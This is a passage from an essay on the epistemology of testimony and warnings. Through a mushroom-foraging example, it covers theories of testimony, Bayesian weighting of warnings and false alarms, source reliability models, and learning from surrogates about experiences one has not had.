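In one of them Stella, a creationist, teaches biology to ten-year-olds. She teaches what she has read in the textbooks, so she tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, but she doesn't believe it and therefore doesn't know it. Her pupils believe her and seem to come to know it. A defender of the transmission view could reply that the scientists behind the textbook have the knowledge and Stella only passes it on.

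That reply won't work for the other case. An eye doctor tells Persia that her drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. He is normally right, but this time the drops have no such effect. Persia ignores him, sees a badger in the car park and later tells her friend Fred about it. Because she had good reason to distrust her eyes, she wasn't justified in believing there was a badger, so she didn't know there was one. Fred has never heard about the drops and has good reason to trust her. If he knows there was a badger, he learned it from someone who didn't know it. Defenders of the transmission view have to deny that Fred knows, which is possible but hard to reconcile with the fact that he did everything a hearer should.

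For warnings, these cases suggest that the hearer should care more about whether the statement is reliable than about the speaker's state of mind. A guide who doesn't believe white mushrooms are dangerous, but recites the official warning word for word, can be as useful to the forager as one who believes it. A speaker may also know something that the hearer fails to learn from him. In another of Lackey's examples, Quinn is so infatuated with Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said, whatever the evidence against it. Kevin truthfully tells Quinn that he is moving to Brooklyn, but Lackey denies that Quinn knows this from being told, since Quinn would have believed the opposite just as readily. A forager who heeds every warning from one revered elder is in a similar position, even when the elder is right.

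### Telling as a guarantee

So far the companion's words have served as evidence. Defenders of the assurance view, including Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman, think this overlooks the assurance a speaker gives in telling someone something. A speaker can only give an assurance on purpose, while evidence such as a footprint can be left by accident. They conclude that an assurance gives the hearer a different kind of reason to believe.

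Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, distinguishes telling someone something from merely asserting it in his presence. A speaker who tells a hearer that it is noon invites him to trust her, and intends him to gain a reason to believe it just by recognising that intention. The invitation makes the reason available to him, but he gains it only if he trusts her. Hinchman therefore thinks Burge goes too far in holding that an intelligible assertion entitles any hearer to believe it.

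His evidence is how people react. If the hearer treats the speaker's answer as no reason at all to think it is noon, she may feel slighted. She has no such complaint if he saw her bang her watch against a lamp post and doubts only the watch, or if he overheard her telling somebody else. Speakers also avoid telling when they don't want the responsibility. Hinchman imagines Stephen, who wants Anna to realise that she was cruel to her mother but dreads the row that telling her would cause. He murmurs, as if to himself, that some of those remarks did seem a bit cruel. If he succeeds, Anna gets evidence of what he thinks but no right to demand that he justify it. Similarly, the forager's companion makes a claim without vouching for it if he says, "That one's poisonous, but don't take my word for it, ask the elder."

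Lackey objects that the guarantee seems to add nothing to the hearer's grounds for belief. Suppose another forager overhears the warning from behind a tree. She knows as much about the companion as the first forager does, but he hasn't addressed her or assured her of anything. It is hard to see why she should be any less justified in leaving the mushroom alone. Hinchman's account lets an overhearer treat the remark as evidence of what the speaker believes, and gives the person addressed a further right to hold the speaker to account. But that right concerns what the speaker owes the person he addressed, and doesn't make the mushroom more likely to be poisonous. If being accountable makes him more careful about what he says, then the guarantee is evidence that the warning is true, and the eavesdropper can use that evidence too.

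Young children pose a further difficulty. Hinchman's kind of telling requires the hearer to recognise that the speaker intends her to recognise something, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most children can't think this way until about five or six, long after they have begun learning from their parents. Petroff, in *Understanding that We’re Getting Told*, also objects to Moran that listeners use what they know about a speaker and the surroundings to work out what he is doing with his words. The forager must judge from such evidence whether her companion is warning her or teasing her, so she relies on evidence before she has any assurance to accept.

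### The claim and the urging

A theory of testimony applies most easily to the part of a warning that is true or false. Austin classed "warn" with "advise" and "order" as acts that give a decision for or against a course of action. Searle objects that Austin's lists sort English verbs rather than the acts people perform with them. This matters for "warn" because the verb covers both making a claim and urging a course of action.

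Searle's tests help to separate a warning's claim from its urging. Asserting something expresses a belief, while requesting or ordering something expresses a desire that the hearer do it. A parent who exaggerates the danger of a pond is therefore insincere in the claim but sincere in urging the child to stay away. The two also differ in what counts as a mistake. The companion can take back "it is poisonous" if the mushroom proves harmless, but he has nothing to correct if the forager ignores his "don't".

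If he gives no reason for his warning, she can still be justified in believing the claim, provided it meets the conditions set by the theories above, and she needn't know anything about toxins. She can't believe the urging, "don't eat it", because it is neither true nor false. She can treat it as a sign that he thinks the mushroom is harmful, which gives her a claim she can believe. Or she can defer to his judgement about what she should do, but then he must know her circumstances and have her interests at heart, as well as being competent about mushrooms. If the mushroom causes a day of vomiting and she is close to starving, "it will make you ill" is true, but "don't eat it" may be bad advice.

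A speaker's motive therefore matters more to the urging than to the claim. Kim (2025), in *How to Guide with Words*, classifies moral advice as a directive that a speaker gives for the hearer's sake while respecting the hearer's autonomy. A landowner who orders foragers to leave his mushrooms alone also gives a directive, but not for their sake, so his order is little evidence that the mushrooms are dangerous.

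Deference is more controversial when the warning is moral. If the companion tells her that picking the mushroom would be wrong, pessimists about moral testimony think something is wrong with her simply taking his word for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, optimists see no more of a problem here than with other testimony. This dispute mostly doesn't apply to a warning about poison, because the forager already wants to stay alive and lacks only the facts.

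### Who is worth asking

The theories so far start once somebody has spoken. Edward Craig, in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), starts earlier, with a person who has to choose whom to ask. He suggests that communities have a concept of knowledge because they need to mark out good informants. A good informant is likely enough to be right for the asker's purposes, is within reach and willing to tell, and has some feature by which the asker can recognise him, since a stranger can't make use of an expert he can't identify.

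Craig distinguishes informants from mere sources of information. A forager found dead beside a half-eaten mushroom is a source of information. An elder who warns against the mushroom is an informant, who understands the question and can add something the asker didn't think to ask about, such as the name of a harmless species that looks the same. This makes informants especially valuable for learning about dangers that killed the people who experienced them firsthand.

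People also recommend informants to others, whose needs may be greater than their own. Someone about to cook the white mushroom for her family needs a more reliable answer than someone who merely wonders about it. Craig argues that the standard for calling a person knowledgeable therefore rises above what a casual asker would require.

This explains why a community would want to pick people to consult about poisons, but it may pick the wrong ones. Since false warnings tend to go untested, an elder who condemns harmless mushrooms may keep his reputation for life. A better test is how often he is right about related matters that people can check, such as which mushrooms cause mild stomach ache or where the edible ones grow. Success there is only indirect evidence that he is right about the deadly ones, but it is better evidence than the survival of villagers who obeyed him.

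### Believing a warning and heeding it

Believing the companion's warning means thinking that the mushroom is poisonous, while heeding it means leaving the mushroom alone because of what he said. The forager can do either without the other. She may doubt him and still put the mushroom down, since she loses only a meal, or she may believe him and eat it because she is starving.

High stakes affect the two differently. The mushroom is no more likely to be poisonous because poisoning would be terrible, so the stakes don't by themselves give her more reason to believe the warning. They do give her more reason to act on a belief she holds only weakly. For heeding, then, a grave danger lowers the standard of evidence, as long as heeding is cheap. The opposite holds for reassurance. If the companion tells her that the mushroom is safe, she risks her life by relying on him, and should want much better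 grounds than she would for a warning. (How probable the harm must be before she acts depends on the size of the losses on each side.)

Some philosophers think that stakes affect knowledge as well as action. Jason Stanley, in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), discusses people who remember that their bank opens on Saturdays. On his view, they know it will be open when little depends on it, but not when they have an urgent bill to pay, although their evidence is the same. His critics reply that the stakes change only whether it is wise to act without checking. The forager doesn't need to settle this dispute. Even if Stanley is right, the relevant stakes are what she would lose by relying on a falsehood. High stakes make it harder for her to know that the mushroom is safe, but barely harder to know that it is poisonous, because she would lose only a meal if she wrongly relied on its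 being poisonous.

The stakes can also affect when a speaker gives a warning. People who fear a disaster often warn of it when they only suspect it, because they would rather give a false warning than miss a real danger. If so, warnings of death may be false more often than warnings of stomach ache, and the forager could reasonably be less sure that a warning of death is true but still take more care to heed it.

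Still, she shouldn't heed every grave warning, because anyone could then keep her from eating anything by exaggerating the danger. Heeding a warning could also kill her if the companion warns her against the only medicine for a fever, so she needs to find out whether he is right.

She should also be careful about what she says afterwards. If she put the mushroom down only as a precaution, she can truthfully tell the next forager that someone called it poisonous. But if she says that it is poisonous, she turns her caution into testimony, and the next forager, who has already heard the companion, may think two people have found this out.

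## How far one warning, or several, should move an estimate

The next forager has heard from two people that the white mushroom is poisonous, but one of them may only be repeating the other. To judge the two warnings together, she first needs to know how much one warning should move her estimate. That depends on how likely poison seemed beforehand and how often the source would call a harmless mushroom poisonous.

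### One warning

Suppose 5% of the unfamiliar mushrooms in this wood are poisonous. The companion warns against 90% of the poisonous ones. Because he is cautious and sometimes confuses species, he also warns against 20% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 of these mushrooms, 50 are poisonous, and he warns against 45 of them. He also warns against 190 of the 950 safe ones. So 45 of his 235 warnings, or about 19%, are right.

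Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer in a form that is easier to extend. It uses odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. For the companion's warning it is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. A 5% chance of poison means odds of 1 to 19, and the warning raises them to 4.5 to 19. The chance of poison is then 4.5/(4.5 + 19), again about 19%.

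The companion warns about 90% of poisonous mushrooms, but only 19% of the mushrooms he warns about are poisonous. These two figures are easy to confuse, and the second is much lower because most of the mushrooms in the wood are safe, so he has many more chances to warn about a safe one by mistake. If half the mushrooms were poisonous, the same warning would raise the chance that a mushroom is poisonous to 82%. Hume made the same point, without numbers, about unlikely stories.

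### When a warning should change the decision

One warning can be enough to change the forager's decision from eating the mushroom to leaving it, even if there is still an 81% chance that the warning is false. Suppose that a safe meal gains her 10, a poisonous one loses her 100, and not eating gains or loses her nothing. If p is the chance of poison, eating is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p on average, which is above zero only when p is below 10/110, or about 9%. The warning raises p from 5% to 19%, so the average value of eating falls from 4.5 to about −11.

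*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) applies the same rule to the body's defences, such as panic, pain and coughing. A defence is worth using when the chance of danger exceeds the loss from responding divided by the loss from being caught unprepared. In Nesse's example, running from a noise in the grass uses 100 calories and a lion attack is equivalent to losing 10,000, so it is worth running if the chance of a lion is above 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of such flights will be false alarms. That figure is exact only if every noise that prompts flight has a 1% chance of being a lion. Some noises are much more likely to be lions, so the share of false alarms will be lower, though still high if most noises are faint.

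### Why a well-meaning source is often wrong

A companion who cares about the forager and knows what she stands to gain and lose should use her threshold and warn her whenever he thinks the chance of poison is above 9%. Many of his warnings will then be false.

An experiment on quality control suggests how much this weakens each warning. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), students inspected items with help from an alarm that showed red for defective and green for intact. Two versions of the alarm distinguished defective from intact items equally well, but one had a much lower threshold for showing red. That version caught 99.6% of defective items instead of 87%, but it also showed red for 65% of intact items instead of 13%. As a result, its green light was right 99% of the time instead of 91%, while its red light was right only 51% of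 the time instead of 82%. By these figures, the lower threshold reduced the likelihood ratio of a red light from about 6.7 to 1.5.

Suppose the companion can tell poisonous mushrooms from safe ones as well as that alarm tells defective items from intact ones, and he sets his threshold for warning to suit the forager. Under the standard model of such detectors, he should warn about 81% of the poisonous mushrooms and 8% of the safe ones, and about 36% of his warnings will be right. If eating a poisonous mushroom would lose her 1,000 instead of 100, he should warn about 97% of the poisonous ones and a third of the safe ones. Only about 13% of his warnings will then be right, but the forager should still heed every one, because at those stakes she should reject any mushroom with more than a 1% chance of being poisonous.

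His warnings stop being useful if he is too cautious. If he warned as readily as the more cautious alarm, his warning would raise the forager's estimate of the chance of poison only from 5% to 7.5%. With 100 at stake, that is below her threshold, so she would do better to ignore him.

*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) estimates what would have happened if authorities had acted on a computer model's forecasts at several volcanoes. For Whakaari in New Zealand, the study assumes that a false alarm costs $500,000 and that one missed eruption in five causes losses of $20 million, so a missed eruption costs as much on average as eight false alarms. At Mount Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, it estimates that the forecasts could have cut losses by about 90%, despite 40 false alarms. This estimate rests on a single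 eruption and assumes that everyone would have left when told to. Ardid and colleagues also acknowledge that the best threshold for an alarm can be known only in hindsight.

People may not evacuate when told to if the last several alarms were false, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. The evidence is mixed. Ardid and colleagues cite some support from tornado warnings, but they also cite tsunami systems that give many false alarms and still get people to evacuate. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people watching road scenes ignored warning sounds that included false alarms, even when the sounds were fairly reliable.

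The wording of a warning may matter as much as the number of false ones. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, had students play 100 rounds of a game in which they chose between risking the loss of 100 tokens and paying a fixed amount to avoid the risk. Some saw the probability of the loss in each round, and others saw only a recommendation based on it. Recommendations worked better when they favoured what the students would sensibly have done without a forecast, but probabilities were better at getting them to do something else. This was apparently because a bare recommendation sounds certain and so loses more trust when it turns out wrong. Giving both kept most of the advantages of each. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, also found that adding a probability improved decisions about whether to salt a town's roads against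 ice. Slightly lowering the rate of false alarms made no significant difference, and people decided worse when the rate was very high or very low. So the companion might do better to say "about one in five of these is deadly, so leave it" than "that's deadly".

### Two warnings, or one warning twice

If a second person warns the forager, she can multiply the odds by 4.5 again only if the two warnings are independent. That is, if we already knew whether the mushroom was poisonous, knowing that one person warned her would not help us predict whether the other would. If the second person would repeat whatever the companion said, his warning was certain once the companion had warned her, whether or not the mushroom is poisonous, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change her estimate.

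| What the forager hears | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance of poison |
|---|---|---|
| One warning | 4.5 | 19% |
| Two independent warnings | 20.25 | 52% |
| A warning and a pure repetition | 4.5 | 19% |
| A warning and another that has an even chance of being a repetition | 7.1 | 27% |
| Silence from one person | 0.125 | 0.7% |
| A warning from one person and silence from another, independently | 0.56 | 2.9% |

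Warnings can also be dependent when people get them from the same source without copying each other. Two elders who have never spoken may have learned from the same teacher, and if he confused two species, they will both be wrong about the same mushrooms. The forager can sometimes find this out by asking each elder how he knows. After one elder's warning, a warning from someone who watched a goat die from eating the mushroom adds more than one from another student of the same teacher, even if the student is more expert.

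In the last row of the table, one warning and one silence leave the forager less worried than she was at the start. These sources usually speak up about poisonous mushrooms, and their silence is stronger evidence of safety than a warning is of danger. If she asks ten people and counts only those who warn her, she will greatly overestimate the danger.

### What the source would have said otherwise

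The companion's 20% rate of warning about safe mushrooms affects the answer as much as his 90% rate for poisonous ones, but it is harder to find out because it depends on what he would have said about mushrooms that may never have come up. If he also warned about 90% of safe mushrooms, his warning should not change the estimate at all, however many deaths he had correctly predicted.

His silence is informative only if he would have spoken up about a poisonous mushroom. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that he has noticed the mushroom in her hand. He then warns her about 45% of poisonous mushrooms and 10% of safe ones. The ratio is still 4.5, so a warning still raises the chance of poison to 19%. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, use this property of Bayes' rule to define complete trust. Under their definition, making a signal rarer by the same proportion,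 whatever the truth, shouldn't change what someone concludes on receiving it. But his silence now lowers the chance of poison only to 3.1%, instead of 0.7%. If he can't see the mushroom at all, his silence leaves the chance at 5%. Similarly, in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026), language models without access to weather alerts gave false reassurance in 26 of 69 cases when an official alert was in force.

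A listener can also learn from what a source leaves out. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) describes the faint praise effect, in which a reference that mentions only a candidate's great taste in ties makes him seem less competent. Similarly, if the forager asks whether a mushroom is good to eat and the elder says only that it has a pretty cap, she probably shouldn't eat it.

If the companion wants the mushroom himself, he might warn about 80% of the safe ones, and his warning would then raise the chance of poison only from 5% to 5.6%. If she thinks he is equally likely to be greedy or honest, his warning raises the chance to 8.7%, which is just short of what would stop her from eating it. A warning counts for more when it goes against the speaker's own interest. If a trader would call his own stock poisonous 30% of the time when it is and 1% of the time when it isn't, his warning raises the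 chance from 5% to 61%.

Some of the people who could have told her the most may be dead. Suppose that the mushroom, if poisonous, kills half of those who eat it, and that she meets three people who have eaten it and are well. If she had picked these three before their meal, the chance of all three surviving a poisonous mushroom would have been one in eight, so their survival would lower the chance that it is poisonous from 5% to about 0.7%. But if she picked them from among the survivors, they would be well whether or not the mushroom was poisonous, and the chance would stay at 5%. To learn more, she would need to know how many people ate it. For the same reason, a mushroom that causes stomach ache may have a worse reputation than one that kills, unless somebody else saw the deaths.

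### Judging the claim and the source together

So far the forager has known how often her companion is right. Usually she has to estimate this too, partly from what he says. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) gives the example of someone who says that the Earth is flat. Hearing this may make a flat Earth seem very slightly more likely and the speaker seem less reliable.

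The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of this. A source is either reliable, in which case it always reports the truth, or unreliable, in which case it answers at random. If h is the prior chance that the claim is true, r the prior chance that the source is reliable, and a the chance that an unreliable source makes the claim anyway, then

chance that the source is reliable, given the claim = hr / (hr + a(1 − r)).

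The companion's 90% and 20% fit this model if r is 70% and a is two thirds. His warning then raises the chance of poison from 5% to 19%, as before, but lowers the chance that he is reliable from 70% to 15%. In general, a claim lowers trust in its source whenever its prior probability is less than the chance that an unreliable source would make it.

The fall is this large partly because the definition of reliability is strict. In this model, one false alarm proves that a source is unreliable, but a well-meaning source with good judgement should give many false alarms. The model is therefore better suited to estimating whether the companion knows anything about mushrooms than how cautious he is.

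In another model, by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, the hearer considers every degree of accuracy a source could have, from always right to always wrong. Suppose the forager thinks higher accuracies are proportionally more likely, so she expects her companion to be right two thirds of the time. He warns her about three species, each of which she had given a 5% chance of being poisonous.

- His warning about the first species raises its chance to 9.5%, just enough for her to leave it alone, but she now expects him to be right only 52% of the time.
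- His warning about the second raises its chance only to 5.5%, and his expected accuracy falls to 42%.
- His warning about the third lowers its chance to 3.7%, because she now thinks he is wrong more often than right.

She has not caught her companion in an error, and all three species he warned her about may be deadly, yet she would eat two of them. Anyone who knows about rare dangers has to make claims that seem unlikely, so a hearer who judges people by how plausible they sound will tend to distrust those who could teach her the most. Part of the trouble is that this model treats each warning as the answer to a question picked at random. If the companion mentions only the few species that worry him and says nothing about hundreds of others, she should count that silence in his favour.

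People do revise their trust in roughly this way. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked 99 people to rate from 0 to 10 how convincing they found claims, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, before and after learning who had made them. A reliable source, such as a specialist nurse, raised the ratings by 1.8 points on average, while an unreliable one, such as a drug addict, lowered them by 0.7. A repetition with 79 other people found a rise of 2.2 and a fall of 1.7. People therefore took an unreliable source's word as evidence for the opposite, which Olsson and Angere's model allows and the basic version of Bovens and Hartmann's doesn't. It is less clear that they were right, since a drug addict who recommends valium has an obvious motive, which may not apply to his views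 on other subjects.

Collins and colleagues also asked people to rate the sources before and after hearing a claim. Expected claims raised trust by about half a point in both samples. Unexpected claims lowered it by 1.1 points in one sample, but the result in the other was too uncertain to show whether they had any effect. In a further experiment with 416 people, those who had first heard a speaker say something expected rated a neutral claim from him 0.6 points higher than those who had first heard him say something unexpected. Participants were rating short invented stories and lost nothing by being wrong. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch studied how people revise their trust in several sources that are independent or share a background, and their results support Bovens and Hartmann's model.

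### How errors become entrenched

Two foragers can hear the same warning from an elder and revise their estimates in opposite directions. Say both initially think a mushroom has a 5% chance of being poisonous. If one thinks the elder is 4.5 times as likely to warn about a poisonous mushroom as about a safe one, his warning raises her estimate to 19%. If the other thinks he is 4.5 times as likely to warn about a safe mushroom as about a poisonous one, it lowers hers to 1.2%. Henderson and Gebharter show in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that different initial views of the source are enough to produce this effect, even if neither person's opinion about the claim affects how she treats the evidence.

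The split can widen if trust also depends on agreement. In the model in *Scientific Polarization* (2017), researchers share their results, but each trusts a colleague's evidence less the further apart their beliefs are. Suppose a villager tells the forager that his dog died after eating the mushroom. If she were sure the story was true, she would put the chance of poison at 60%, and if she were sure it was false, at 4%. If she gives the story a 20% chance of being true, her estimate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 4% = 15.2%. But if she distrusts the villager so much that hearing the story from him makes her think it less likely to be true than she did before, her estimate falls below the 5% she started with, even though he reported evidence of poison.

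Trusting a source too much can also entrench an error. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) describes a learner who attends only to some of the available testimony. She believes the reports because she trusts the source, and she trusts the source because its reports agree with what she believes. More reports then make her more certain without giving her any independent check. In the simulations of *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), a long enough run of misleading results can lead even a community that agrees on the truth to agree on a falsehood.

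Revising trust in a source according to how plausible its reports are may also achieve less than it seems to. In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) simulated agents that each received ten reports from one source and had no other evidence about the claim. Agents that revised their trust after every report ended up about as accurate as an agent that always assumed the source was right two thirds of the time. None of them recognised a consistent liar, because they trusted him slightly at first and he never contradicted himself. Knowing in advance how often such claims are true helps an agent spot liars, but if such claims are very rarely true, the agent may hardly listen to anyone who makes them, even a source that is nearly always right.

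Hahn and colleagues contrast this method with checking a source's past reports against what happened. When the forager checks the companion's record with milder mushrooms, she should count both how often he was right and how often he called a harmless one dangerous, because she needs the two figures to work out how far his next warning should move her estimate.

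## Whether someone else's verdict tells you how it would be for you

Suppose the forager has checked her companion's record and trusts him completely. He tells her that a durian, a strong-smelling fruit from Southeast Asia, was the best thing he ever ate. She can be sure that he enjoyed it, but she still has to work out whether she would. This step is easy with a deadly mushroom, because most poisons affect most people in much the same way. It is harder with tastes, illnesses and new ways of life, and a few philosophers doubt that anyone can do it for some of these.

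### What only experience teaches

The best-known sceptic is the philosopher L. A. Paul, whose *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) starts from Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary has learned every scientific fact about light, eyes and brains, but she learns what it is like to see red only when she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson's story belongs to a debate about whether everything is physical, but Paul needs only the weaker lesson that Mary couldn't have known beforehand what seeing red is like. Mary therefore couldn't have known whether she would find red delightful or frightening, or how intense the feeling would be.

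David Lewis made a similar point about Vegemite, an Australian spread he had never tasted. He thought no description, however thorough, could teach him its taste. Hearing that it resembles Marmite would help only someone who had tasted Marmite.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way. It is personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be her, for instance by replacing her deepest preferences. Eating a durian is transformative only in the first sense. Becoming a vampire would be transformative in both. Paul uses this example in *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience* (2014). In it, all your friends have accepted the bite. They tell you they love their new lives but can't explain them to a mere human. You can't imagine those lives, and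 you have reason to discount your friends' enthusiasm because they now have the preferences of vampires.

Paul's real-life example is having a first child. Many people make this decision by picturing what it would be like for them. To do so rationally, they need at least a rough value for each outcome, which they can weigh by its probability. But if nobody can know what having a child is like before having one, they have no grounds for assigning those values. More cautious rules don't help. Choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome still requires knowing how bad each worst outcome would be. Someone might guess correctly, but Paul counts that as luck. She concludes that it isn't rational to have a child, or to remain childless, because of what you think having one would be like.

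Some critics reply that parenthood is less mysterious than Paul suggests, since a woman who brought up a much younger brother already knows something about it. Paul thinks that looking after other people's children is too different from having one's own to help most people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, she also answers that if someone's earlier experience was similar enough, having a child would not be transformative for that person.

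Paul's conclusion applies only to choices that depend on what an experience is like. She allows that a visitor could rationally agree to try Vegemite without knowing its taste if a tourist board paid foreigners a large sum to do so. Many warnings also don't depend on knowing what the experience is like. The forager doesn't need to know what liver failure feels like to know that dying of it would be worse than missing a meal. The argument casts more doubt on warnings about circumstances the hearer would go on living in, such as an illness or a new country.

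### Valuing what one cannot imagine

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, but nobody can describe it. It seems rational to look, although you can't imagine what you will see. If so, people can learn the value of an experience from others without learning what it is like.

Paul answers that someone who looks into the box for this reason isn't choosing on the basis of what the experience is like. She also thinks that an important personal choice is authentically someone's own only if they assign the values themselves. Her example is Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but decides against having one because studies find that parents are less happy on average. Paul finds this bizarre because Sally's own feelings play no part in her decision.

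In Bloom (2019), *Arguing with the Vampire*, a vampire defends Sally's use of studies about other people to decide whether to have a child. The vampire argues that Sally would be foolish to refuse antibiotics just because everything she knows about them comes from their effects on others. The vampire herself tried LSD and avoided heroin because of what others had told her. She considers both decisions rational and her own, and says that Sally's choice is still Sally's. Bloom's narrator quotes Paul's reply that the studies show how children and happiness are related on average for other people, and don't show that a child would make Sally sad.

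Paul's appeal to authenticity concerns how Sally ought to decide. It doesn't show that other people's reports are poor evidence about how her life would go. Her point about averages is more serious, because an average can hide large differences. Bloom himself cites a comparison of 22 countries in which parents were happier than childless people in Norway and Hungary but less happy in Australia and Britain.

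Sarah Moss illustrates this worry with an invented example. Suppose half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who isn't sure whether she will have an epidural then doesn't know that her own chance is 50%. Moss is right about this, but the woman can still estimate her chance. If a quarter of women decline, about 63% of the others must call the experience miraculous. If she thinks she is equally likely to accept or decline, she can put her chance at about 37%.

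Paul also concedes that if you had a perfect physical duplicate who had a child and then told you how to value the outcomes, you could decide in the ordinary way. You probably still wouldn't know what having a child was like. She sets this case aside as science fiction, but it seems to matter more than she suggests. It shows that you can learn from someone else how to value an experience you haven't had, provided they are similar enough to you. Experiments could partly settle how similar they have to be.

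### Experiments with surrogates

A surrogate is someone whose reaction to an experience is used to predict one's own. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert and colleagues (2009) tested whether a surrogate's reaction is a better guide than information about the experience itself.

In their first experiment, female undergraduates each had a five-minute speed date with a male student. Before the date, some saw his photograph and a short profile, including details such as his height, home town and favourite film. The others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him, on a scale from 1 to 100. Each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date, and rated it afterwards. According to Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009), seeing the other woman's rating instead of the profile reduced the error in these predictions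 by 49%. Even so, 84% of the women thought that a profile would help them more than another woman's rating in predicting how much they would enjoy a date with a different man.

In the second experiment, 88 students each wrote a story and were told that another student would use it to classify their personality as type A, B or C, with C the least flattering. Before predicting how they would feel if judged type C, some read descriptions of the three types, while others saw only how one student had felt after receiving that verdict. The single report reduced the error in their predictions by 63%. Here, too, people expected information about the event to be more useful than another person's reaction.

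These are large improvements, but the first experiment was small. The paper's abstract gives a sample of 25, while Time mentions 33 women, perhaps including some who only supplied ratings. The result also doesn't depend only on women having similar tastes, because the other woman's rating would reflect things about the man that his favourite film would not, such as whether he was dull company. A five-minute date is also unlikely to change what anyone cares about. The experiments are good evidence that people underrate surrogates in everyday matters, but much weaker evidence about becoming a vampire or a parent.

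In real life, people who hear what an event was like for someone else usually know something about the event too. Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings*, studied how people combine these two kinds of information. In the first of five studies, they analysed answers from 591 people, nearly all students, who imagined learning that they had kidney disease and predicted how happy they would be after a year with it, on a scale from 1 to 9. Ten real patients had reported an average of 6.5, a little below the participants' own current average of 6.8. Participants who read only a description of the disease and its treatment predicted 3.8 on average. Those who also saw the patients' average predicted 4.4, and those who saw only the patients' average predicted 5.7.

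In later studies, Walsh and Ayton varied the average happiness that patients reported and invented an illness, piciloma, so that participants would have no existing beliefs about it. The last column below shows how much the prediction rose, on average, for each extra point of happiness that patients reported.

| What participants saw | Patients' average 3 | Patients' average 5 | Patients' average 7 | Rise per point |
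|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 10 patients | 3.95 | 4.78 | 5.85 | 0.48 |
| Average of 10 patients and a description | 4.59 | 5.01 | 5.42 | 0.21 |
| Average of 1,000 patients | 4.01 | 5.07 | 5.97 | 0.49 |

Participants gave the patients' verdict about half weight, and less than half of that once they had a description to imagine from. The pattern was much the same on a scale from 1 to 21, so it probably wasn't caused by people avoiding the ends of a short scale. But none of the participants went on to develop the illness, so Walsh and Ayton had to assume that the real patients' happiness was the right answer for the participants too. Their studies therefore don't settle how much people should rely on surrogates.

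### How much weight to give a surrogate

The forager can use the formula that applied to two similar mushrooms, this time for two similar people. Let m be what she would expect without any report, y the surrogate's reaction, and s the correlation between their reactions to things of this kind. If their reactions vary by the same amount and follow a normal distribution, then

estimate = m + s(y − m).

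Suppose her enjoyment of unfamiliar fruit averages 5 out of 10, and her companion gives durian 9. If s is 0.8, she should expect 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 8.2. If s is 0.2, she should expect 5.8. If their tastes tend to be opposite and s is −0.5, she should expect 3, so the verdict of someone with reliably opposite tastes can be useful too.

She can estimate s by comparing their reactions to foods they have both tried. The foods should be as much like durian as possible, since two people who agree about apples may disagree about durian, which one missionary ranked above the best fruit in Europe and others have compared to dead cats. How similar two people are in general may matter less than whether they agree on the subject at hand. This might be one reason why "asking a stranger can be as good as asking a friend", in the words of the subtitle of *Predicting what we will like* (2015).

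With several surrogates, she can replace y with their average. If any two people's reactions, including hers, have the same correlation s, the weight on the average of n people is

ns / (1 + (n − 1)s).

When s is 0.1, this gives one surrogate a weight of 0.1, ten surrogates 0.53, and a thousand 0.99. The participants in Walsh and Ayton's studies gave the average of ten patients a weight of about half, which would be reasonable if they thought people react very differently to illness. But then they should have relied almost entirely on the average of a thousand patients, and they gave it no more weight than the average of ten.

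They may have thought they differed from the patients as a group, in which case more patients wouldn't help. They were mostly students in their early twenties, so this could have been sensible if the patients were much older. But it is hard to see what special difference they could have had in mind for an illness they had never heard of.

An average that deserves nearly full weight may still be a poor guide to one person. With s at 0.1, a thousand surrogates still leave 90% of the variance in the forager's own reaction unexplained. The average is her best estimate, but she should expect it to be some way off. This supports part of what Paul says about Sally, who can rationally use the average for parents but can't be confident that it describes her. For a poison that affects nearly everyone alike, s is close to 1 and much less uncertainty remains.

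### Adaptation and memory

The formula assumes that the surrogate is reporting what the forager wants to predict. The kidney patients had been ill for at least a year. If people adapt to dialysis, their happiness may be a good guide to her second year of illness but a poor one to her first month. Walsh and Ayton cite evidence that healthy people make the opposite mistake, because they imagine the initial shock and forget that it will fade. She should look for surrogates at the stage she cares about. For a three-night stay at a camp, she would learn more from a new arrival than from someone who had lived there for years and no longer noticed the flies.

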